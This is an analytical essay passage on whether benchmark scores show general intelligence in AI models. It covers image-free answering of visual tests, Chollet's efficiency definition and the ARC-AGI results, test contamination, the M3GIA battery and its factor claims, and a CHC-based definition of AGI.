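One objection is that working out an answer from incomplete information takes intelligence. A doctor who reads that a patient has a fever and a bad cough will suspect pneumonia before looking at the X-ray. In the CHC model, this would draw on acquired knowledge and fluid reasoning. An AI model that scores well on clinical cases without the scans may know a great deal of medicine, and Asadi and colleagues say that their study does not refute the models' ability to reason from text.

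The objection is right that a high score without the images can be evidence of an ability, but it is a different ability from the one in the benchmark's name. A hospital that chose a model for its score on radiology questions would expect it to find a tumour on a scan, even when the patient's history gives no reason to suspect one. Medical knowledge will not help with that if the model cannot read the scan.

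Success on several tests is strong evidence of general intelligence only if the tests do not all depend on the same ability. A visual exam adds to the evidence from a written one because it should also require interpreting images. If a model can answer half of the visual exam from the text alone, its score partly repeats the result of the written exam, and counting the two as separate successes overestimates the breadth of the model's abilities.

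Some shortcuts also don't involve the kind of inference that the objection has in mind. The text-only model that beat the radiologists had learned from the questions and answers of one dataset, and much of what it learned may be useless on chest X-ray questions from another source. A blind score alone cannot show whether a model relied on medical knowledge or on quirks of the dataset. Testing it on new questions written by different people could, since only the medical knowledge should carry over.

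### Whether models ignore the images they receive

A model that can answer a visual question without the image may still use the image when it has one. A person can name the colour of a ripe banana without looking, but will still notice a green one when they see it. Asadi and colleagues say they do not claim that models never use images.

What happens inside a model is harder to establish. Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage Probes*, labelled an answer as a likely mirage if the model gave nearly the same response with and without the image. The model's internal activity while it had the image partly predicted this label, most clearly for VQA-RAD, where the text gives little help. They hypothesise that models have two ways of answering without an image. A model may infer the answer directly from the text, or it may form something like a false image and answer from that. Their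 labels are also uncertain, because a model that reads an image correctly may give the same answer it had guessed without it.

A more direct method is to change the image and see whether the answer changes with it. Ye and colleagues made 600 pairs of plots with labelled points. Both plots in a pair come with the same question, such as what the coordinate of a named point is, but the point is in a different place in each. A model gets credit only if it answers correctly for both plots. A model that doesn't use the image gives the same answer twice, so it always fails. A Qwen model with 7 billion parameters solved 77% of the pairs, so it must have used the images.

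However, the same researchers found that a model can improve on a visual benchmark without learning to see better. They trained a smaller Qwen model on geometry problems by rewarding correct answers, and its accuracy on new problems rose from 17.5% to about 41%. They then trained another copy with a grey rectangle in place of every diagram. Tested with real diagrams, this copy scored about 30%, which is roughly half the improvement of the first. For the 7-billion-parameter model, training with grey rectangles produced 78% of the improvement. Both copies of the smaller model still needed diagrams during the test, and without them neither improved by more than a few points. But much of what they had learned could not have come from looking at diagrams. In two longer training runs with real diagrams, the small model's accuracy on the geometry problems rose to about 44% and 45%, while the share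 of plot pairs it could solve fell from 45.5% to about 41%.

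## Skill on known tasks and the ability to handle new ones

Training can raise a model's score on a visual benchmark without improving its vision, as the geometry experiment with grey rectangles showed. François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, had already described a more general version of this problem in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). He separates skill at a task from intelligence, which he defines as how efficiently a system gains new skills. He argues that developers can give a system almost any level of skill at a task they know in advance, so such skill is weak evidence of the system's intelligence.

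### How developers buy skill

One way is to build knowledge into the system. In the 1970s, many researchers expected that playing chess at the highest level would require a program to have general abilities such as planning and learning, because people use those abilities when they play. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997 by searching through possible moves with methods its engineers had designed for chess. Neither the program nor the knowledge gained from building it was of much use beyond similar board games.

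The other way is to add training data. OpenAI Five, a system for the video game Dota 2, beat top human players after the equivalent of 45,000 years of practice. Within days of OpenAI letting the public play against it, people who were not champions found reliable ways to win. Chollet compares such systems to a very large lookup table that stores situations with the right responses and handles a new situation by copying the response to the most similar stored one. With enough stored situations, the table could play any video game well, but it would fail as soon as the game changed.

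Skill at chess is good evidence of a person's intelligence. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a strong player must have learned it with a general ability that can also be used to learn many other skills. This inference depends on how people learn, and Chollet denies that it holds for a machine that acquired the same skill in a different way. His argument applies to exams too. A student who passes a physics exam has learned the subject from a few books and a few hundred exercises, whereas a developer can train a model on millions of pages about every subject in the exam.

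### The parts of Chollet's definition

Chollet always measures intelligence relative to a scope, the set of tasks that the system could learn to do. A comparison with people should use a scope of tasks that people can learn. Three other quantities affect how much credit a system gets for a skill within the scope, and Chollet defines each by the length of computer programs. His reference point is the shortest program that does the task well enough.

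Prior knowledge is the share of that program that the system has at the start. Knowledge unrelated to the task barely counts, so a system is not penalized just for being large. Experience is the relevant new information the system receives during training, measured against the length of the same program. Repeating material the system has already learned does not add to experience.

Generalization difficulty is how far a task goes beyond the training. It is measured by how much of a program that succeeds at the task is missing from the simplest program that does perfectly in training. If nothing is missing, the difficulty is zero. In Chollet's example, a system learns that the point at −0.75 on a line is "false" and the point at 0.15 is "true". The simplest rule is that positive numbers are true, but the next point, at −0.1, is also true. A system that stored both training points and compared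 the new one with them would have got it right, because −0.1 is closer to 0.15. That system would have needed a longer program than the simplest rule, but the extra length would have prepared it for a new case.

Each task then contributes roughly this amount to the system's intelligence:

skill × generalization difficulty ÷ (prior knowledge + experience)

The full formula also weights tasks by how much people value them and averages over the courses of training that could lead to the skill.

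Suppose two systems both reach a skill of 0.8 on a new game with a generalization difficulty of 0.3, and both gain experience of 0.4 from practice. The first starts with prior knowledge of 0.1 and the second with 0.6, perhaps because its developers trained it on similar games. The first gets 0.8 × 0.3 ÷ (0.1 + 0.4) = 0.48, and the second gets 0.8 × 0.3 ÷ (0.6 + 0.4) = 0.24. On an ordinary benchmark, they would tie. The full definition would separate them further, because the second system's prior knowledge also makes the game less new to it.

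Nobody can calculate these quantities exactly for a real model, since there is no general method for finding the shortest program. Under this definition, a system that could do every task perfectly from the start would score zero because it would never have to generalize, a result many people will find odd. Chollet does not present his definition as the only correct one, and he accepts that skill is the right measure for anyone who only wants the task done, such as the buyer of a chess program.

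### ARC-AGI, a test made of new tasks

Chollet put the idea into practice with the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now called ARC-AGI-1. Other researchers later modelled ConceptARC on its coloured-grid puzzles. Each of the 1,000 puzzles in Chollet's corpus has its own rule, and he kept 200 private. The puzzles require no language or school knowledge, only concepts that Chollet considers close to innate in people, such as objects, goals, small numbers and simple shapes.

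For five years, the test was very hard for AI. The winner of a 2020 competition solved about 20% of the private puzzles by searching through combinations of hand-written operations. Language models did worse, with GPT-3 scoring 0% in 2020 and GPT-4o scoring 5% in 2024. Then OpenAI's o3, a model that reasons at length before answering, scored 75.7% within a computing budget of $10,000 and 87.5% with 172 times as much computation. Willison (2024) quotes Chollet as saying the result showed an ability to adapt to new tasks "never seen before in the GPT-family models". OpenAI had trained o3 on the public training puzzles, as the rules allow.

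The ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit that Chollet founded with Mike Knoop, released ARC-AGI-2 in March 2025. It has the same format, but its puzzles combine several rules or steps, and people take about 300 seconds per puzzle instead of 30. An average person solves 60%, according to *OpenAI's o3 model scores 3% on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark*. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best entry in that year's competition reached 24%.

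*ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) replaces the puzzles with small games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and has a handful of actions, but no instructions and no stated goal. It has to learn what the actions do and what counts as winning through trial and error. Each game has several levels, and later ones combine what the player learned earlier. The designers avoided letters, numbers and familiar symbols. They also checked that random play would almost never win, and that no short program could solve two games at once.

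The score depends on how few actions the player uses compared with people. If the human reference for a level is 10 actions and a model takes 20, the model gets (10 ÷ 20)², or 25%, for that level. If it takes 100, it gets 1%. Later levels count for more. The score roughly measures efficiency in Chollet's sense, using actions in place of experience.

At launch in March 2026, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5%. Claude Opus 5 raised the record from 7.8% to 30.2% in July, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*. In early September, GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9%. ARC Prize's *Results*, a running list of scores, shows the leading models close to the maximum on all three versions.

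| Version | Released | Early score of a leading model | Best score by November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 2019 | 0% (GPT-3, 2020) | 98.5% (several models) |
| ARC-AGI-2 | March 2025 | about 3% (o3, April 2025) | 95.8% (GPT-6.2) |
| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | 0.5% (Claude Opus 4.6) | 100% (GPT-6.2) |

Smaller, specialized systems have caught up too. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that four teams passed 85% on the competition's private ARC-AGI-2 puzzles. The results came out on December 4, and the winner, Yi-Chia Chen, scored 91.25% with a system that runs offline.

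### How GPT-6 Astra compared with people

GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% score depends on keeping its hidden reasoning from one move to the next. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* compares two set-ups. In the standard one, which is the same for all developers, the model keeps only the notes it writes, and GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% at best. The other uses a feature that OpenAI built to keep the hidden reasoning as well. The later GPT-6.2 Astra shows a similar gap, with 100% in OpenAI's set-up and 70.3% in the standard one, where Claude Fable 5.2 leads with 81.2%.

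The standard set-up gives every model the same conditions, and ARC Prize believes that a future general intelligence should manage under them. But people playing the games remember their reasoning from one move to the next, so the second set-up is arguably closer to how humans were tested.

In OpenAI's set-up, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the human reference on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. The organisers had expected people and AI to still differ in efficiency even after models learned to finish the games. They now say that once a leading model has learned how a game works, it generally plays about as efficiently as people.

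ARC Prize states that people can solve 100% of the games, meaning that at least two of the ten people who tried each game finished it. A typical person would not finish all of them. The human reference for each level also comes only from players who completed it, so it is a fairly demanding standard.

The run that scored 99.9% cost $18,817, or about $340 for each of the 55 games in that part of the test. ARC Prize paid its human testers much less, about $13 per game attempted plus $5 for each one completed. Chollet's main formula leaves out money and computation, though he suggests that other definitions could include them.

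ARC Prize calls the result meaningful progress in generalization but does not claim that GPT-6 Astra has general intelligence, since the games are small, follow fixed rules and have definite goals. It said the same when it launched the benchmark, before any model had done well. Chollet had higher expectations for ARC-AGI-1 in 2019. He suggested that a system with human-level results on it could learn a wide range of human tasks from a few demonstrations, but warned that this was speculative and that the test might have shortcuts he had not foreseen.

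### Training for the test

Chollet wanted a test that nobody could practise for. *ARC-AGI-3* concedes that developers probably have practised for the first two versions, intentionally or not. A developer can have a model invent puzzles in the same style and solve them, check the solutions automatically, then train the model on the reasoning that worked. Repeating this could produce millions of puzzles. The private test puzzles would still be new, but most would closely resemble something in the training data.

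The Foundation's evidence for this comes from Gemini 3 Deep Think. Models receive ARC puzzles as rows of digits, each standing for a colour. The Foundation's instructions didn't name the test or mention colours, yet the model's reasoning correctly referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta. The model had evidently seen ARC puzzles. This is weaker evidence of deliberate practice, because the public puzzles have been online since 2019.

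Beger and colleagues tested the effect of familiarity more directly. They replaced the digits with symbols such as "&" and "@", keeping the logic of every puzzle the same, and gave both versions to GPT-5.2. In two runs on the public ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, its accuracy fell from 77% to 63% and from 81% to 67%. On ARC-AGI-2, it fell from about 23% to 17% and 13%. They conclude that the model had adapted too closely to the usual digits, but they call the experiment preliminary, and symbols could also be harder for a language model to process for other reasons. The model kept most of its accuracy on both sets of puzzles. If familiarity caused the drops, it accounts for about a sixth of the ARC-AGI-1 score and about a third of the ARC-AGI-2 score.

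High scores on the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles also did not reliably predict high scores on the ARC-AGI-3 games. In ARC Prize's list, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small have similar scores on the puzzles (83.9% and 81.7%) but very different scores on the games (72.4% and 2.6%). GPT-5.6 scored slightly higher than Claude Opus 5 on the puzzles (92.5% against 90.4%) but much lower on the games (7.8% against 30.2%). This pattern could come from different amounts of practice on puzzles, or from real differences in planning or memory, which only the games require.

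Specialized systems show more clearly that similar scores can come from very different training. Faisal reports that a model with only 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, scored 35.7% on the public ARC-AGI-2 leaderboard. ARC Prize lists 36.5% for Inkling, a far more general model, although the two scores may come from different sets of puzzles. Vakde's *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents* describes another small model, which learned only from ARC puzzles, in an hour and a half on a single graphics card. Vakde considers ARC-AGI-1 still unsolved as a test of learning from little data if language models and systems trained on many artificial puzzles are excluded.

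Chollet's definition does not clearly favour either kind of system. The small models had very little training, all of it relevant, while the language models had an enormous amount, most of which has nothing to do with coloured grids. The small models also have a much narrower scope, since they can only do ARC puzzles.

For ARC-AGI-3, the Foundation took stricter precautions. Only 25 of the 135 games are public, and these are easier than the private ones and deliberately omit many of their mechanisms. The Foundation also released a program that scores 100% on the public games by replaying human moves, to show that a score on them means nothing. It found that programs designed to help models with known games do not carry over well. A strategy program that researchers had written for a few of the public games raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but left it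 at 0% on another.

These precautions make simple memorization an unlikely explanation for the scores of late 2026, but developers could still have trained their models on many invented games. ARC Prize does not report how much such training GPT-6 Astra had. ARC Prize's score accounts for the actions a model takes within a game but not for its prior knowledge, which Chollet's formula also includes in the denominator. GPT-6 Astra's result is therefore strong evidence that it can work out an unfamiliar game quickly, but weaker evidence that it would be as efficient at a task unlike anything in its training.

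The organisers plan to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027, with tasks that require new ideas. Critics of AI evaluation sometimes complain that sceptics change the standard whenever a machine succeeds. Chollet answered in 2019 that intelligence lies in the process of acquiring skills, so no skill on a fixed task could demonstrate it. This answer is consistent, but if each test stops counting once developers have had time to prepare for it, success on any test is only temporary evidence, and the best evidence comes from the first results on a new one. The first results on ARC-AGI-3 were below 1%, and near-perfect ones followed within six months.

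### The rules behind correct answers

A new puzzle rules out a memorized answer, but a model can still solve it with a rule that works only by accident. Beger and colleagues found this in some of the correct answers they examined on ConceptARC. Some of the models' rules used the digits that represent colours, which are arbitrary labels. In one puzzle, the solver should remove the top and bottom objects. Gemini 2.5 Pro proposed sorting the shapes by size, then by the number of their colour, and removing the first two. This rule fits the examples but gave the wrong answer on the test grid.

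The researchers also counted words in the rules that accompanied correct answers. People more often used words about objects, such as "shape", "line" and "square", while the models more often used words about the grid, such as "cell", "row" and "value". This may be because the people saw pictures and the models saw rows of digits. Beger and colleagues acknowledge that people might use the same shortcuts if they had to work from digits, which nobody has tested. But they point out that researchers had taken high scores in this format as a sign of humanlike abstraction.

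A single answer also doesn't reliably show how a model solves a puzzle. When the researchers ran 48 of the puzzles three times, the overall rates hardly changed, but a model's rule fell into the same category all three times in only about 55% of cases. The same model may find the intended idea on one attempt and an accidental pattern on the next.

Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026), in *ConceptARC at Scale*, looked for more stable evidence by testing each rule many times. They wrote a program that generated 1,600 new puzzles about the 16 ideas in ConceptARC, each with three examples and ten test grids. A model that has understood the rule should get all ten right. The best of the open models they tested, Qwen3.5-27B, got 63% of the grids right on average, but no model got all ten right on more than 24% of the puzzles.

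The stricter figure is low partly because the criterion is strict. A model that applied the right rule but erred on 5% of grids would get all ten right only 60% of the time. If a model's successes were unrelated, however, an accuracy of 63% would produce ten correct grids on only about 1% of puzzles. A result near 24% therefore suggests that the best model had a reliable rule for many puzzles and an unreliable one, or none, for the rest.

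Mondorf and colleagues also examined the models' internal activity. Puzzles that required the same operation, such as recolouring or moving an object, produced similar activity even when their rules and scenes were very different. Puzzles about the same idea, such as "inside and outside", did not group together as clearly. The models seem to have formed general concepts, but not the ones the test's designers had in mind. The study covered only open models that are well behind the leading ones.

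### The same puzzles as pictures

Leading models now solve almost all ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, but nearly all published tests give them the grids as text, so the scores do not show that they can solve the puzzles from images, as people do. In 2023, *Comparing Humans, GPT-4, and GPT-4V On Abstraction and Reasoning Tasks* found that GPT-4V, the version of GPT-4 that accepts images, did substantially worse on ConceptARC than the text-only version. Beger and colleagues measured the difference between text and image input for models from 2025, all using a medium amount of reasoning. In some runs, the models could also write and run Python programs.

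| | Text | Images | Images, with Python |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 77.1% | 5.6% | 29.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 60.2% | 5.2% | 6.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.0% | 4.2% | 5.8% |
| People | not tested | 73.0% | not tested |

ConceptARC's puzzles are meant to be easy for people, yet the same models did well on much harder material. In the Stanford mirage study, Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly answered 68% of the questions on MMMU-Pro, which covers subjects such as medicine and engineering, when it was given the images. The formats explain part of the contrast. The Stanford study gave four answer options for each exam question instead of MMMU-Pro's usual ten, so someone guessing would get about a quarter of the questions right but would solve almost no grids. The blind tests also showed that a model can answer many exam questions without looking closely at the picture. This doesn't work for a coloured grid,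 because everything the solver needs is in the image.

Other visual puzzles gave similar results. Beger and colleagues cite several studies that used Bongard problems, in which the solver has to say what distinguishes six pictures on the left from six on the right. Multimodal models did poorly on them, mainly because of trouble with vision rather than reasoning. The models also seemed to have more trouble perceiving the patterns in artificial versions of Raven's matrices than reasoning about them.

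All these results are from 2025 or earlier, and the models of late 2026 may read grids far better, so the gap may have closed. These models still seem to differ more in visual ability than in exam results, since scores vary far more from model to model on Chartography than on MMMU-Pro. But these scores only compare models with one another, so they don't show how people would do.

### When failure is misleading

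The psychologist Chaz Firestone warned in 2020 that comparisons between people and machines can go wrong in both directions. A system can succeed on a test without the ability in question. It can also have the ability and fail because of the input format or the test conditions, so poor performance does not prove a lack of what cognitive scientists call competence.

On ConceptARC, models that received the puzzles as images often stated the right rule but drew the wrong grid. One reason is that they had trouble judging the grid's size, and a grid of the wrong size counts as wrong even if the rule is right. When o3 could write programs, it used image-processing software to read the picture, and its accuracy rose fivefold from 5.6%. More reasoning time without the software did not help. This suggests that the main difficulty was getting the details out of the image, and that the 5.6% score badly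 understated o3's reasoning ability.

People also answered by colouring in a grid with an editing tool, while the models had to write out a table of numbers. An exact comparison would give both the same input and way to respond, which may not be possible. The two set-ups for ARC-AGI-3 present the same difficulty, because GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in one and 99.9% in the other, which let it keep its reasoning between moves. The lower score reflected the conditions at least as much as the model's ability to work out a game.

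Some failures cannot be explained away like this. Reading a picture accurately is itself an ability, and the CHC model includes visual processing among the broad abilities that make up human intelligence. If a model cannot tell how many rows a grid has, its low score is fair evidence of weak vision but poor evidence of weak reasoning. The distinction makes little practical difference to someone who wants a model to read circuit diagrams. It matters a great deal for a claim about general intelligence, because weakness in one ability has different implications from weakness in all of them.

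Beger and colleagues could tell weak vision from weak reasoning only because they asked models for the rule as well as the answer. Asking for the rule has limits, since a model may be able to apply a rule that it describes badly.

### Whether general intelligence has to be even

Uneven abilities do not by themselves count against general intelligence, because people have them too. Spearman's equation can be used to predict how uneven a person's scores should be. If someone takes ten different tests, each with a loading of 0.6 on *g*, and the parts of the scores not explained by *g* are unrelated to each other, the scores will scatter around the person's own average with a standard deviation of 0.8. The gap between their best and worst results will typically be about 2.5 standard deviations, or 37 IQ points. Larger gaps also have ordinary causes. For example, a blind person would fail every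 test that uses pictures, and nobody would conclude that they lacked general intelligence.

Chollet makes a related point by comparing intelligence to physical fitness. Fit people tend to do well at running, swimming and sit-ups, so their results would show a general factor of fitness. Yet human bodies are suited to only a tiny part of the universe, and even a very fit person could not survive on Venus. He considers human intelligence general in the same limited way, broad across the tasks that matter to people but unsuited to most other imaginable tasks.

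How even a system's skills must be to count as general intelligence depends on the definition. ARC Prize defines artificial general intelligence as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. A system could meet this standard with very uneven skills, for example by far exceeding people in mathematics and only matching them in reading a grid. It would not meet the standard if it were unable to learn a skill that people learn easily. By that standard, the image results of 2025 counted against the models of the time, whatever their exam scores.

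*ARC-AGI-3* objects to the common description of models as having "jagged" intelligence. It argues that models reason well where they have enough knowledge of a field and a program can check their answers in training, and much less well elsewhere, whereas human reasoning is not tied to particular fields. This overstates the contrast, since people also reason better about what they know. The account also predates GPT-6, whose success at unfamiliar games is hard to attribute to knowledge of a particular field. But it offers a plausible reason for the uneven results. Exams have plenty of study material and an answer key, so training should work best on tasks like these.

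Uneven abilities weaken the evidence that any single score provides. Someone who passes professional exams in several subjects can almost certainly say which of two shapes is inside the other. Predicting the same of the models of 2025 would often have been wrong when the shapes were in a picture. An exam result helps predict a person's other abilities because those abilities usually go together in people, but researchers have to find out separately which abilities go together in models.

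## Test batteries built on theories of human abilities

One way to find out which abilities a model has is to test each one separately, as psychologists do with people. Since 2024, several groups have built or proposed test batteries for models based on theories of human abilities. A high score across such a battery should be better evidence of general intelligence than a high score on one exam, provided that the battery covers the right abilities for models and its questions measure them.

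### M3GIA

Song and colleagues offer M3GIA as an alternative to the exams they criticise. It covers five of the broad abilities in the CHC model: fluid reasoning, acquired knowledge, visual processing, mathematical knowledge, and reading and writing. They left out memory and speed because, in AI systems, these depend heavily on outside technology such as databases. They also left out hearing because few models in 2024 could process sound. The list therefore comes from research on people, adjusted to what models could do at the time.

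The test has 1,800 multiple-choice questions of 18 types, with 300 questions in each of six languages (English, Chinese, French, Spanish, Portuguese and Korean). Psychologists helped design the questions and label the abilities each one requires. Some types follow established intelligence tests, such as Raven's matrices. Others resemble everyday tasks, such as following the plot of a comic strip or adding up a restaurant bill. Questions that depend on culture come from sources in each language instead of translations.

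Song and colleagues tested 24 models and 480 people, 80 for each language. The three best models scored about 60%, compared with 77% for people.

| Ability | People | Gemini 1.5 Pro | GPT-4o | GPT-4V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading and writing | 78.1% | 77.1% | 79.6% | 77.5% |
| Acquired knowledge | 79.1% | 75.8% | 72.3% | 74.8% |
| Mathematical knowledge | 65.4% | 60.8% | 42.8% | 46.4% |
| Fluid reasoning | 69.7% | 54.3% | 50.1% | 51.9% |
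| Visual processing | 81.1% | 53.8% | 46.3% | 52.4% |
| All questions | 76.9% | 62.4% | 59.8% | 59.2% |

The models came close to people in language and knowledge, which they could learn from text. For Gemini 1.5 Pro, the best model overall, the widest gaps were 27 points in visual processing and 15 in fluid reasoning. GPT-4o was also far behind in mathematics. Within fluid reasoning, it almost matched people at deduction (59.2% against 60.0%) but scored 29 points lower at working out a rule from examples. These models are long out of date, and newer ones may have a different profile. The breakdown still shows the advantage of a battery, because an overall score of 60% would have hidden these differences.

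A blind test also suggests that M3GIA's questions depend on their images. Without the images, GPT-4V's score fell from 60.7% to 36.6% overall, and from 48.0% to 23.9% on the visual-spatial questions, which is about the guessing rate for four options.

The overall score of 36.6% probably overstates how easy the questions are to answer without images, because a third of them never had one. If GPT-4V did equally well on that third in both tests, its score on the other two thirds must have dropped by an average of about 36 points. That would put it close to the guessing rate on the questions that originally had images. By contrast, the models in the Stanford mirage study answered almost half of MMMU-Pro correctly without images. But GPT-4V is the only model that Song and colleagues tested this way, and stronger models may find shortcuts that it missed.

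M3GIA takes its algebra and geometry questions from school exam papers and one set of reading passages from school exercises. Together these make up 240 questions, or 13% of the test. The answers to 1,170 questions came from the internet, so developers may have trained models on some of them. School questions are a reasonable way to measure mathematical knowledge, which the CHC model counts as an ability. But if they are acceptable here, the problem with exam benchmarks cannot simply be that they use exam questions. M3GIA improves on those benchmarks mainly by balancing several abilities and scoring each one separately.

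The greater variety partly answers the objection that a score reflects performance on only one kind of question. But every question is multiple choice, so the format still affects the scores.

### The claim that a general factor has emerged

Song and colleagues argue that the general factor of human intelligence "has also emerged in large models". Part of their evidence is that models strong in one ability tend to be strong in the others. Within each group of similar models, the same two models usually take the top two places, a pattern they call "winner takes all".

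This is a positive manifold, but 24 models is a small sample, and they differ greatly in size and training. The weakest got about 25% of the questions right, no better than guessing. If some models are worse at everything, scores on different tests will correlate whatever the cause. Factor studies of many more models are a better test of the claim.

The rest of the evidence comes from a statistical model of the human results. In confirmatory factor analysis, researchers specify in advance which tests reflect which abilities, then estimate the loadings, which measure how strongly each test reflects its ability. Song and colleagues linked each of the 18 question types to one of the five abilities, and the five abilities to a general factor. They fitted a separate model for each language, using 60 people to build it and 20 to check it. They then used the loadings from the human data to calculate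 a general score for each AI model. This score correlated above 0.93 with the AI models' overall accuracy. They interpret this as a sign that AI models have a cognitive structure similar to that of people.

The correlation does not support this conclusion, because both numbers come from the same answers. The general score and overall accuracy are differently weighted totals of a model's accuracies on the 18 question types, and two such totals will correlate strongly almost regardless of the weights.

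Suppose, for example, that overall accuracy counts all 18 types equally, while the general score gives nine of them a weight of 3 and the other nine a weight of 1. Suppose also that accuracy varies equally on every type and is completely unrelated from one type to another, so that there is no general factor at all. The correlation between the two totals is then:

sum of weights ÷ √(18 × sum of squared weights) = 36 ÷ √(18 × 90) = 0.89

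If accuracies on every pair of types correlate at 0.5, the figure rises to 0.99. The weights in this example are arbitrary and have nothing to do with human intelligence. The check on 20 people has the same flaw, because it also compares the general score with overall accuracy.

A real test would check measurement invariance between people and models, but 24 models are too few for that. Even the human loadings are uncertain, because 60 people per language is a small sample for estimating the roughly 40 parameters in a factor model of this form. Song and colleagues also accept a fairly loose fit, treating a value above 0.8 on a common fit index as adequate, while many psychologists would require at least 0.9.

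These problems also affect the general scores. With the human average set at 100, GPT-4o scored 86.5 in English and between 63 and 81 in the other five languages. The claim that the best models had reached the lower end of the human range is based on the English result. However, that result depends on the assumption that the human loadings apply to GPT-4o, and some of the variation between languages may come from the small samples used for each factor model.

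Song and colleagues also trained multimodal versions of five Qwen language models of different sizes in the same way. The English score barely changed between 7 and 14 billion parameters (53.4 and 52.8), then rose to 66.1 at 32 billion. They suggest that general intelligence may emerge between 14 and 32 billion parameters, but a jump in the total score cannot show that a new general capacity caused it.

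### Whether visual benchmarks separate the abilities they name

Song and colleagues criticise MMBench for grouping its tasks into abilities without a theory. Xiong, Zou and colleagues (2025) tested such groupings statistically in *Aligning MLLM Benchmark With Human Preferences via Structural Equation Modeling*. They used the scores of more than 190 multimodal models on MMBench and on BLINK, the test of visual perception. Structural equation modelling is a family of methods, including confirmatory factor analysis, for relating observed scores to unobserved variables.

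As their main check on the groupings, they divided the average correlation between tasks for different abilities by the average correlation between tasks for the same ability. This ratio is a form of discriminant evidence and should be well below 1 if the groupings are good. Researchers usually take a value above 0.90 as a sign that two labels describe much the same thing.

Both benchmarks failed this test. On BLINK, the ratio for "mid-level" and "high-level" vision was 1.21, so results on tasks with different labels agreed more closely than results on tasks with the same label. On MMBench, the ratio for reasoning about an object's attributes and comparing several objects was 1.03. Removing redundant and weak tasks raised it to 1.20. This resembles the overlap that Desai and colleagues found between text benchmarks for reasoning and those for knowledge.

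Xiong and colleagues then built their own benchmark, Gold, around perception, memory and reasoning, three abilities taken from the psychologist Jean Piaget's account of how children's thinking develops. They started with 85 tasks from MMBench, BLINK, MMMU and MME and kept 12 that had strong links to their assigned ability and did not largely repeat one another. The highest ratio between two abilities was 0.86, just inside the usual limit. Gold's overall score correlated 0.74 with human ratings of the models, compared with 0.70 for MMMU and 0.27 for BLINK.

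The separation is better than in the older benchmarks, but the connection with Piaget is loose. The reasoning tasks are exam subjects from MMMU, such as economics and electronics, and the memory tasks include recognising landmarks and works of art. Gold therefore relabels some of the exam material whose value as evidence is in dispute. It also matches human ratings only slightly better than MMMU does, and leading models already had almost perfect scores on some of its tasks in 2025.

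Xiong and colleagues also use the word "ability" differently from most psychologists. They treat an ability as something formed from task scores, just as a household's wealth is the total of its savings and property, whereas in M3GIA's factor model the ability is supposed to produce the scores. A reasoning score like theirs can be a useful summary, but it does not meet Borsboom's standard for measuring reasoning, because their approach does not require that a capacity for reasoning cause the right answers. Their study supplies some of the missing validation evidence for models, much of it unfavourable to existing labels, but it does not establish how the models reach their answers.

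### A definition of AGI based on the CHC model

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) uses a longer list of abilities. It defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that matches or exceeds a well-educated adult in the breadth and level of its mental abilities. It divides this into ten abilities worth ten points each, so a system with 100 points would count as AGI.

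They chose the CHC model because it draws on more than a century of research into how people's test scores correlate, and because nearly all major individual intelligence tests now follow it. Kevin McGrew, who combined the two theories behind the model, is one of the authors. According to *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026), the ten abilities come from a list of 16 after the removal of six physical or sensory ones, such as smell and touch.

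| Ability (10 points each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

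GPT-4 got no points for visual processing because the version tested could not take images. GPT-5 got four points, two for perception and two for generating images and video. It got none for visual reasoning, which includes working out which flat pattern cannot fold into a cube. Yet the closely related GPT-5.1 answered 76% of MMMU-Pro questions correctly in the Stanford study, so a high exam score can hide this kind of weakness.

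A model can reach right answers by using a strength in one area to make up for a weakness in another, which Hendrycks and colleagues call a "capability contortion". For example, a model that cannot store new memories can keep a whole document in its current input, and one that recalls facts unreliably can search for them. Both methods work up to a point, but the first takes a lot of computation and may fail on a task that lasts for weeks. Testing memory separately can reveal the weakness.

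The definition specifies tasks, with a few examples of each, rather than a fixed set of questions. People can grade a system by hand or use the best tests available at the time. A high score on an existing dataset is usually necessary for credit but not sufficient. To guard against contamination, the paper recommends rephrasing the questions or using similar new ones. Because the grading is flexible, two graders may reach different totals. The published scores also come without a human sample for comparison, so nobody knows how many points a typical well-educated adult would get.

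The CHC model provides a list of abilities that doesn't depend on any argument about AI, but it doesn't specify how to test or combine them. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out that the evaluator still has to choose how to adapt human tests, how much weight to give each ability, and what conditions to allow for images and memory. Such choices can greatly affect scores, as GPT-6 Astra's very different results in the two ARC-AGI-3 set-ups showed.

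The choice of abilities matters just as much. M3GIA covers roughly the first five abilities in the table, on which GPT-5 scores 40 of 50 points (80%). It scores only 17 of 50 (34%) on the other five. A battery like M3GIA would therefore give a much more favourable view of GPT-5 than one that tested memory, hearing and speed.

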